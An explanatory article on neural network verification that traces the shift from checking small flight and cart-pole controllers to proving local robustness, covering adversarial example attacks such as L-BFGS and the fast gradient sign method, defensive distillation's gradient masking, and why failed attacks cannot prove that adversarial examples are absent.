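# Adversarial examples and the turn of neural network verification toward local robustness

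## Neural networks, formal proof and the controllers that were checked first

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A proof covers even the inputs that nobody has tested, which is why engineers would like one for software that flies an aircraft or steers a car. Until the mid-2010s, the few attempts dealt mostly with small controllers, networks that read a handful of sensor values and return a command. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture make accurate image classifiers fail. An adversarial example is an input that is very close to one the network labels correctly but that gets a different label. The discovery suggested a new property to prove, called local robustness, which means that every input within a stated distance of a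 given input gets the same label.

Local robustness has since become the standard example of a verification problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest between verification tools and illustrates a single problem with a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, a robustness threshold and a time limit. Controllers that act on a physical system have a separate contest.

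### What a network computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The input layer holds numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the readings of some sensors. Each neuron (or node) in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The results travel forward, layer by layer, to the output. The weights are set during training and do not change afterward, so the same input always produces the same output.

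Most of the relevant networks use ReLU as their non-linear function. ReLU is defined as max(0, z), so it leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) calls these two conditions the phases of the node.

A classifier outputs a score for each class and labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. When the margin falls below zero, the label changes.

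A network small enough to check by hand makes all this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and two classes, with the margin

m = 2 − ReLU(x1 + 1) − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.2).

At the starting point (0, 0), the ReLU on x1 outputs 1 and the ReLU on x2 outputs 0, so m = 1 and the predicted class is well ahead.

The two ReLUs switch phase along the lines x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.2, which cut the plane into four pieces. Within each piece, called a linear region, the same ReLUs are active throughout and the network is a linear function. Around the starting point, m = 1 − x1 and x2 has no effect. Across the line x2 = 0.2, the formula becomes m = 1.8 − x1 − 4·x2, so a change in x2 affects m four times as much as an equal change in x1. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, though many of them may correspond to no input.

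### How far away is a change of label?

The answer depends on how one measures distance. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change made to any single input value, so with two input values, the points within L∞ distance t of the origin form a square. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the points within L2 distance t form a disc. For images, a small L∞ distance means that no pixel has changed by much, though all of them may have changed a little. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) notes that L∞ is widely used in robustness verification.

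For the small network the exact L∞ distance to a label change takes a few lines. Raising x1 or x2 can only lower the margin or leave it alone, so the lowest margin in the square of half-width t sits at the corner (t, t). As long as t is at most 0.2, the margin there is 1 − t, which is safely positive. Beyond that,

m(t, t) = 2 − (t + 1) − 4·(t − 0.2) = 1.8 − 5t,

and this reaches zero at t = 0.36. Every input closer than 0.36 keeps its label. Take t slightly above 0.36 and the corner has lost it.

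The nearest change is at a different point when measured by L2 distance. The network is more sensitive to x2, so the shortest path moves mostly along x2. The closest point on the line 1.8 − x1 − 4·x2 = 0 is roughly (0.11, 0.42), at a distance of 1.8/√17, or about 0.44. A statement that a network is robust up to some number therefore means little without the distance measure.

### Getting a machine to prove it

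Nobody can find the worst corner by eye when there are thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers use two older tools, linear programming and SMT solvers. A linear program minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve one efficiently even with many variables. Within a single linear region, finding the smallest margin in the square is a linear program. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. To prove robustness, the user asks the solver whether any input in the square has m < 0, and the proof succeeds if the solver shows that none does.

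With a half-width of 0.3, the solver has to consider the phases of both ReLUs. The ReLU on x1 is always active because x1 stays above −1. If the ReLU on x2 is inactive, the margin is 1 − x1, which is at least 0.7. If it is active, the margin is at least 1.8 − 0.3 − 1.2 = 0.3. The margin is positive in both cases, so the formula has no solution, which proves local robustness at 0.3. With a half-width of 0.4, the solver can return the point (0.4, 0.4), which is an adversarial example because m = −0.2 there.

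A ReLU has two linear phases, so a solver can handle each unit by splitting it into two cases. Ehlers attributes the difficulty that ordinary SMT solvers have with larger ReLU networks to this splitting, since they must work through many combinations of phases before they reach an answer.

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves a true property or finds a counterexample. A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. For example, the margin m of the small network can change by at most 5 per unit of L∞ distance, 1 from x1 and 4 from x2. Such a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input is called a Lipschitz constant. Since m starts at 1, the label cannot change at any distance below 0.2. This argument is sound, but it cannot prove that the label stays the same up to a distance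 of 0.3, even though it does so up to 0.36.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, so in practice it can still run out of time. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

### Fuel gauges and flight control

Aircraft engineers had a use for such bounds well before adversarial images became a concern. In a December 1999 patent application, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski considered a network that replaces a look-up table, such as one that takes three numbers describing the position of the fuel surface in a tank and returns the quantity of fuel. Large tables with many inputs are cumbersome, and a network is more compact. But civil aviation regulation is particularly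 strict about new algorithms, and in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, Zakrzewski (2001) attributed the absence of neural networks from safety-critical systems to their reputation for unpredictability.

His method divides the permitted range of inputs into small rectangular cells, evaluates the network at every corner, and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the output in between. With a single input, the function can rise or fall from each end of an interval no faster than the constant allows. Its graph must therefore lie in the overlap of two cones, and the highest and lowest points of that overlap are guaranteed bounds. A similar calculation, which also uses a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, bounds the largest difference between the network and the look-up table it replaces. If the bounds are too loose, one repeats the procedure with smaller cells. *Verification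 and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* extends the technique to networks built from polynomials, which also serve as replacements for look-up tables.

This verification gave a guarantee for the whole input range. It worked because the network had few inputs and the right answers were already in the table. A grid with 100 values per axis has a million points for three inputs, but it would have 100⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Zakrzewski cautioned that when a network estimates fuel from sensor signals, his bounds hold relative to the simulation model of the tank, and if the model is inaccurate, the network will be too.

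NASA's engineers working on neural flight control for an F-15 research aircraft could specify precise error limits for a network but had no accepted way to prove that it met them. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) gives sample requirements for a network that supplies stability derivatives, the coefficients that describe how the aircraft responds to, say, a movement of the rudder. The maximum error was to be 15% and the average error under 5%, over a flight envelope from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and from Mach 0.2 to Mach 1.6. The check was a test on data held back from training. The same report says that no standard methods existed for verifying neural networks, even those that no longer learn in flight.

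### The cart and the pole

A controller is harder to verify than a network that replaces a table, whose answers can be judged one at a time. Each command from a controller changes the state from which it computes the next one, so an error that looks harmless may build up over many steps. In 2015 Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried to verify a whole control loop in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a standard exercise from control theory, in which a cart moves left and right on a rail to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The network takes the state of the system, described by the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and returns the force to apply to the cart.

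The unsafe states are those in which the pole has fallen or the cart has run out of track. In the version used in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987), the controller fails once the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the centre, and any path that avoids those states counts as a success. Scheibler and colleagues give no such limits for their version, in which the cart must also reach a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall, but the requirement has the same form.

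They used bounded model checking, which describes a possible failure in one formula. In the formula, the system starts in a permitted state, the network outputs a force, and the physics determines the next state. This repeats for k steps, after which the system is in an unsafe state. If no values satisfy the formula, the system cannot reach an unsafe state at step k from any permitted start. The proof does not cover step k + 1, which requires adding another copy of the network and the physics to the formula.

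The network used a smooth S-shaped function containing an exponential in place of ReLU, so it had no linear regions and linear programs were of no use. The physics involved sines and cosines. The verification therefore used iSAT3, one of the few SMT solvers that could handle such functions. iSAT3 works by narrowing the interval in which each variable can lie. For example, if h = x + y, with h between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3 and y between 4 and 10, then the sum is at least 5, so h must lie between 5 and 9, and y cannot exceed 8. The solver repeats this process, splits an interval when it cannot narrow them further, and backtracks when an interval becomes empty. It rounds outwards so that it never loses a real solution, which keeps its proofs sound. It is not complete, because it may end with a small box that may or may not contain a solution.

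The first difficulty was representing change over time. iSAT3 does not accept differential equations, so the researchers translated the simulation program used to train the network. The program advances in control steps of 20 milliseconds, divides each into ten smaller steps, and computes the accelerations four times in each smaller step. Because iSAT3 does not accept loops either, they had to write out all ten passes. This produced more than 400 constraints, with hundreds of auxiliary variables for intermediate results, before they had begun to check longer periods.

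The solver handled long chains of small constraints badly. To avoid tightening intervals endlessly by tiny amounts, it discarded any improvement below a threshold. Along a chain of hundreds of constraints, the lost precision added up and forced more splitting. With a lower threshold, the solver had to store millions of bounds instead. It also processed variables in an unfavourable order and kept recomputing intervals it had just computed.

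As a remedy, Scheibler and colleagues hid the chain inside five special functions built into the solver, four for the next state of the cart and pole and one for the network's command. The solver then had only five quantities to handle per step. For a single step of the simpler property, the number of variables fell from 46,907 to 145. The table gives some of their running times, with limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory.

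| Property | Steps | Simulated time | Plain translation | Special functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 20 ms | 2.07 s | 0.34 s |
| Simple | 3 | 60 ms | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| Simple | 4 | 80 ms | out of time | 0.43 s |
| Simple | 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75 s |
| Complex | 2 | 40 ms | 78 s | 0.48 s |
| Complex | 3 | 60 ms | out of time | 0.98 s |
| Complex | 10 | 0.2 s | out of time | 1.74 s |

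The 500 steps were for the simple property, which concerns the states the system can reach from a given range of inputs and mostly needs reasoning forwards, from inputs to outputs. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which is much closer to what people mean by safety. Checking it requires reasoning backwards through nested exponentials, and the longest run reported for it covers a fifth of a second. The paper concludes that its approach could handle only rather short horizons and very basic safety properties.

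The network was also small. Scheibler and colleagues give no node count, but Ehlers reports that the difficulty arose at 26 nodes and that Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier had worked with 6.

Controllers that balance a pole have remained hard to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest for tools that verify controllers. One of its twelve problems is a cart and pole with the same 20-millisecond control step and a ten-second horizon. Only one of the four participating tools, CORA, verified it, and only after shrinking the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of the control steps makes the problem hard. None of the networks in the contest has more than a thousand neurons.

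### What makes an image a cat?

The specifications for these systems all came from outside the network. The cart and pole caused difficulties, but it was clear what to prove. Two inequalities, one for the angle and one for the position, describe failure completely, and they would be the same if a human or a mechanical governor did the balancing. Zakrzewski's specification was his table, and NASA's was its percentages.

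An image classifier has no such specification. It should label an image "cat" exactly when the image shows a cat, but no one can define those images in terms of pixel values. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) write in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier would ideally match the labels that a human assigns, so image classification lacks "a formal specification in the usual sense". Ehlers makes the same point about handwriting. Saying exactly what separates a 2 from a 7 in all common styles is so difficult that people normally leave the task to a learning program. The gap is hard to close because people use a network when they cannot write down the definition they would need to check it.

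Local robustness gets round this by borrowing a human judgement at one point. Take an image that somebody has already labelled, choose a distance d, and require that

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d, then label(x′) = label(x),

where x is the chosen image, x′ is any other input and the bars stand for L∞, L2 or some other distance. A solver can work with this, since it contains only arithmetic and the network itself. It asks for much less than correctness. Ehlers admits that checking images close to known examples departs from the classical aim of formal methods, which is to verify correct behaviour in all cases, and he considers that aim unrealistic without a complete specification. The formula also takes for granted that every input within distance d deserves the same label. Huang and colleagues leave the choice of region to the user, and they state as an assumption that a human would put everything inside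 it in the same class.

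## What the attack experiments of 2013 to 2016 found

Local robustness is worth proving because accurate classifiers don't always have it. The experiments showed that they usually lack it, even for changes to the input too small to see. Each experiment used an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example but may miss one that exists.

### Getting past a filter

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before 2013. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the first publication to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by altering the text of the emails. Spammers have no particular need to keep their changes small, and in the early work the changes could extend to every character. Researchers began looking for the smallest possible change later, when they worked with images.

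Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that they posted online four years later, attacked malware detectors and a digit classifier. Each classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for the malicious class and negative for the legitimate one. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker tries to

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

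where d is a distance that suits the application. The attack uses the gradient of g, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each input value, to find the direction in which the score falls fastest. It takes a small step that way, returns to the edge of the permitted region if it has stepped outside, and repeats until the score stops improving.

In the digit experiment, the attack made a linear support vector machine classify a "3" as a "7". It could change the image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to switching about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The result looked only faintly like a 7, and the change did not have to be invisible.

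The malware detectors counted keywords in the structure of PDF files. Removing content can corrupt a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Attackers without access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but mainly because their scores were almost flat away from the boundary, which gave the search no slope to follow. The attack worked better on neural networks once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files.

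### The smallest change that works

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the problem round. They looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a target label l, they wanted to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

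where r is the change and f gives the network's label. Solving this exactly for every wrong label and taking the shortest r would give the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example. That distance is the pointwise robustness of the network at x, written ρ.

The exact problem is too hard, partly because a label jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

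minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss, which training reduces, is small when the network gives label l a high probability. For a fixed c, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method that combines gradients with a running estimate of curvature and keeps each pixel within its range. The constant c sets how heavily the sum weights distance. If c is too high, the image barely moves and keeps its label, and if c is too low, the label changes but the image moves further than necessary.

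A line search therefore tries a series of values for c. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe its aim as the value that yields the closest adversarial example. (Szegedy and colleagues write of the smallest c, which would make sense only if c multiplied the loss.)

This procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the search may settle in one that isn't the deepest. The adversarial examples it finds are real, but closer ones may exist, so the reported distances are upper bounds on ρ.

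The distances were still very small. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, a large classifier that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The average distortion across 64 AlexNet examples was 0.006508. They define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, so on a scale from 0 to 1 this is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. They printed a random selection of the examples, and AlexNet labelled every altered image in it "ostrich".

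They also tested networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs mislabelled only 1.64% of the test digits. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to 0%.

Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 was about sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes and made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size, and someone who tested a network with random noise would probably miss the problem.

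Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each attack exploits an accident of one training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, then trained a 100-100-10 network and a differently shaped one (123-456-10) on the first half and another 100-100-10 network on the second. They made adversarial examples for the first network and tested all three on them. The table shows the error rates, along with those for random noise of similar size.

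| Network tested | Trained on | Adversarial, 0.062 | Noise, 0.06 | Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | Noise, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 (the one attacked) | first half | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| 123-456-10 | first half | 26.2% | 2.6% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 100-100-10 | second half | 5.9% | 2.4% | 43% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% rate is modest, though more than twice the rate for noise. A minimal change only just crosses the first network's boundary, so it often falls short of another's. The enlarged changes are stronger evidence because they fooled a network that shared no training images with the first in 43% of cases, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The rates also depend on which network the attacker starts from. Examples made for the 123-456-10 network fooled the first network only 6.25% of the time before enlargement.

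### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. Others blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the networks are too linear. The earlier results gave this some support, since fooling a linear classifier of digits had taken an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the deep network's 0.058.

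A linear score w·x, where w is the list of weights, changes by w·η when η is added to the input x. If no input value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that η = ε·sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average absolute value m, the score then rises by ε·m·n. The increase therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the L∞ distance stays at ε.

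For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the average weight is 0.01 and every value changes by one grey level, 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. For a digit with 784 pixels and weights of the same size, it would move by only 0.03. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel. With equal-sized weights, the typical movement is then smaller by a factor of √n, about 388 for the colour image, which leaves 0.015. This is why random noise has little effect. The movement would not grow with the number of inputs if the weights shrank in proportion.

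A ReLU network is exactly linear within each linear region, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are close enough to linear over small distances for the same trick to work. Let J be the loss for the correct label y. Near x,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ,

where gᵢ is the derivative of J with respect to input i. Each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and each term is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the sign of gᵢ. Hence

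η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient, which the ordinary training software already computes, and no search at all.

With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the method changed the label GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank and that people read the altered digits easily. For a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

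The linear account can also explain transfer. If adversarial examples fill broad regions in certain directions, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, an example made for one network will often work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the attack direction and found long stretches of wrong labels rather than isolated pockets. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A third model, built to respond only near particular points, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

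The method took so little computation that it could generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training. Training on them cut the deep network's error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Most later attempts to make classifiers robust are versions of this adversarial training.

### Later attacks

The fast gradient sign method usually changes an image more than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to estimate the shortest distance to a change of label more accurately. For a linear score, the nearest point of the boundary has an exact formula, so DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes, usually within three steps. On GoogLeNet, its average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, against 4.7% for the fast method at the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images.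 On digits, DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than the L-BFGS attack and took 110 milliseconds instead of more than four seconds. However, it is not guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example. On the small two-input network checked by hand earlier, x2 has no effect at the starting point (0, 0), so DeepFool would move straight toward (1, 0), although the nearest change of label is only about 0.44 away.

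In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. It computes a saliency map of how each pixel affects each class score, then picks the pair of pixels that does most to raise the target class's score and lower the others. It sets both pixels to full brightness and repeats. In 270,000 attempts to turn a digit into a chosen different digit, 97.10% succeeded, and the successful ones altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. Such changes are plainly visible, so Papernot and colleagues asked 349 people to read samples of the digits. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed. These results support the assumption that an altered image should keep its original label, but they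 also show that it sometimes fails.

All these attacks on images fed exact pixel values to the network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed the images on an office printer, photographed them by hand with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They did nothing to help the adversarial changes survive printing and photographing. With the fast method at ε = 16 on a scale of 255, the classifier labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images correctly, against 79.8% of the photographed originals. Attacks that take many small steps lost more of their effect when the images were photographed. The most damaging one left Inception v3 with 1.0% accuracy on the digital files but 60.0% on the photographs. Some printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different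 network.

Whether an adversarial example still works after printing depends on how the attack is set up. In a later test described in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary attacks, but attacks designed to account for printing reduced the model's accuracy to zero in many cases.

### Classifiers ten years on

The networks in these experiments are now obsolete, but image classifiers are still vulnerable. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that an ordinarily trained network correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Its accuracy falls to 0% under an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

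Adversarial training improves robustness considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the same limit of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's. On ImageNet, the average accuracy under attack is 46.69% with half that limit. One of the ImageNet models tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drops from 79.1% to 53.1%. A stronger attack could lower any of these figures further.

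### What one example settles

A single adversarial example within the stated distance of an input refutes local robustness at that input. Anyone can check the example by running the network once and measuring the distance. The refutation holds however the attack found the example, even if the search was far from optimal.

An attack has to be checked on an image that can be stored. An optimiser works with continuous numbers, but a stored pixel value is one of 256 levels, and rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their images before counting an attack as successful. They could still make Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

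An adversarial example at distance d also shows that ρ is at most d. As Carlini and Wagner explain, attacks give upper bounds on robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof. A failed attack gives no bound of either kind. Szegedy and colleagues took a first step toward proving a lower bound by bounding how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input.

The experiments caused alarm because the attacks succeeded on nearly every image, in networks with excellent test accuracy. A single adversarial example would have shown a failure at only one point. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out images drawn from the same source as the training images. It estimates how often the network will be right on further images from that source, and adversarial examples do not invalidate that estimate. But people had also taken high accuracy as a sign that the network had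 learned what a 3 or a dog looks like, and would therefore treat nearly identical images alike. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a "Potemkin village" because they worked well only on naturally occurring images.

The same doubt applies to the held-out test that NASA's engineers used for their flight-control network, since it too checks only sampled points. An adversarial example may lie right beside each of those points yet almost never appear in a sample. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often adversarial examples appear, and left the question to future research.

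## Why failed attacks cannot show that adversarial examples are absent

An attack can prove that an adversarial example exists for a given input by finding one, but if it fails, a different attack might still succeed. Several defences gained a reputation for robustness because attacks on them had failed, then lost it when someone tried a different attack.

### From testing to proof

Let B be the set of inputs within distance d of a correctly classified image x. Exactly one of these two statements is true:

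- some input in B gets a different label from x;
- every input in B gets the same label as x.

An attack checks the labels of a limited number of points in B. A single point with a different label proves that B contains an adversarial example. If all the points it checks have the right label, B may still contain an adversarial example unless the attack has checked every point, which is infeasible for images. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit may change by one grey level, B contains at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

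Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguish testing, which means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, from verification, which means giving convincing reasons to expect that the system will behave properly across a much wider range of conditions. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". If testing finds n inputs that fail, the engineer knows that at least n inputs fail. Security requires a reason to believe that at most n inputs fail, and for local robustness n must be zero.

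They still thought testing was useful, because the classifiers of 2017 broke so easily that it was enough to expose their flaws. They expected verification to become necessary once defences improved. But the same post introduces CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and says that if a defence keeps its accuracy against one of them, the test "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This overstates what a test can show and contradicts their own argument. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018), a later version, claims only that the defence overcomes that particular implementation of the attack.

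### Two ways to miss

The small network from the first section shows how a reasonable attack can fail. Its margin is

m = 2 − ReLU(x1 + 1) − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.2),

and its label can change at any L∞ distance above 0.36. Suppose the fast gradient sign method starts at the origin with a step of 0.5. Only x1 affects the margin near the origin, so the method leaves x2 alone. It arrives at (0.5, 0), where m = 2 − 1.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the label is unchanged. At the corner (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 2 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so an adversarial example was there all along.

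Taking many small steps instead of one does not help, since the slope in x2 stays at zero along the whole path. A random starting point helps if its x2 is above 0.2, as it is in 30% of the square, because the gradient then involves both inputs and the steps lead to the corner. The probability that ten random starts all miss is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Restarting an attack many times is therefore worthwhile, but the 30% figure comes from the formula for m, and in a network with thousands of ReLUs, nobody knows what share of the starting points lead to an adversarial example.

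One could also give up on gradients and sample B at random. If a fraction p of B is adversarial, the probability that N independent samples all miss is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must fall to 0.05, so

N ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

If one point in a million is adversarial, it takes about three million random samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. A computer can easily run a small classifier that many times. But p, the fraction of B that is adversarial, is unknown. Three million samples without a hit justify 95% confidence only that p is less than about one in a million, and an attacker who can choose the input needs just one adversarial point.

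The adversarial fraction can also be far below one in a million. In the small network, 6% of the square of half-width 0.5 is adversarial. At a half-width of 0.37, just beyond the exact limit, the fraction falls to about one point in 1,750. In a network with more inputs, it can shrink much faster. A region half as wide as B in each of 784 directions fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of B, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it.

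A statement about probability may still be useful when the danger is random noise rather than someone choosing the input. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that issues high-confidence certificates for large networks on which the exact verifiers of the time reached no conclusion. But local robustness, as defined here, allows no exceptions, however rare.

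### The defence that stopped every known attack

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of researchers taking failed attacks as evidence of robustness. Papernot and colleagues proposed it as a way to protect any feed-forward classifier by retraining it once. According to Carlini and Wagner, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Defensive distillation alters the last step of a classifier, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The method first divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. A first network trains at a high temperature, such as 100, and its probabilities for each training image become the labels for a second network of the same shape, which trains at the same temperature.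 The second network then runs at temperature 1. The softer labels were meant to keep it from fitting its training images too closely, and so to remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and confirmed that all the earlier attacks failed. They then applied three new attacks, each for a different distance measure, and all succeeded on every image. The defence did increase the average distance to an adversarial example with a randomly chosen target label, from 0.33 to 0.60 in L2 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.16 to 0.18 in L∞ on MNIST. Both increases fall far short of the near-immunity that a 0.5% attack success rate had suggested.

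They also worked out why the earlier attacks had failed. During training, the network's scores are divided by a temperature of 100 before the softmax, so it learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. The average total size of the scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. After training, the temperature returns to 1 and the scores are no longer scaled down. If the top score exceeds the next by 500, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, but the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the probability to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The L-BFGS attack and DeepFool then have no gradient to follow, so they stop where they started.

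Enlarging the scores does not move the boundary between labels. If the small network's margin m is multiplied by 100, it still reaches zero at a distance of 0.36. Carlini and Wagner showed that L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the scores by T before computing the loss. Other attacks failed for different reasons. One version of the saliency-map attack uses the scores directly and so avoids the rounding, but it gives equal weight to changes in every score, including those of classes too unlikely to matter, and the larger scores made this weakness worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

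The attacks all relied on the gradient of the network as the defender had built it, and the defence had spoiled that gradient. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot call this gradient masking. Because the attacks shared this weakness, their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have seemed to someone who saw only the results. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports that new attacks broke seven later defences, all accepted at a single conference, ICLR.

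### How close do good attacks come?

The evidence so far may show only the limits of weak attacks. The attacks that broke distillation were much stronger, and if the best attacks nearly always find the nearest adversarial example, their failure would be strong evidence that there is no adversarial example nearby. Checking whether they do requires the true distances to the nearest adversarial examples, which only a complete verifier can supply.

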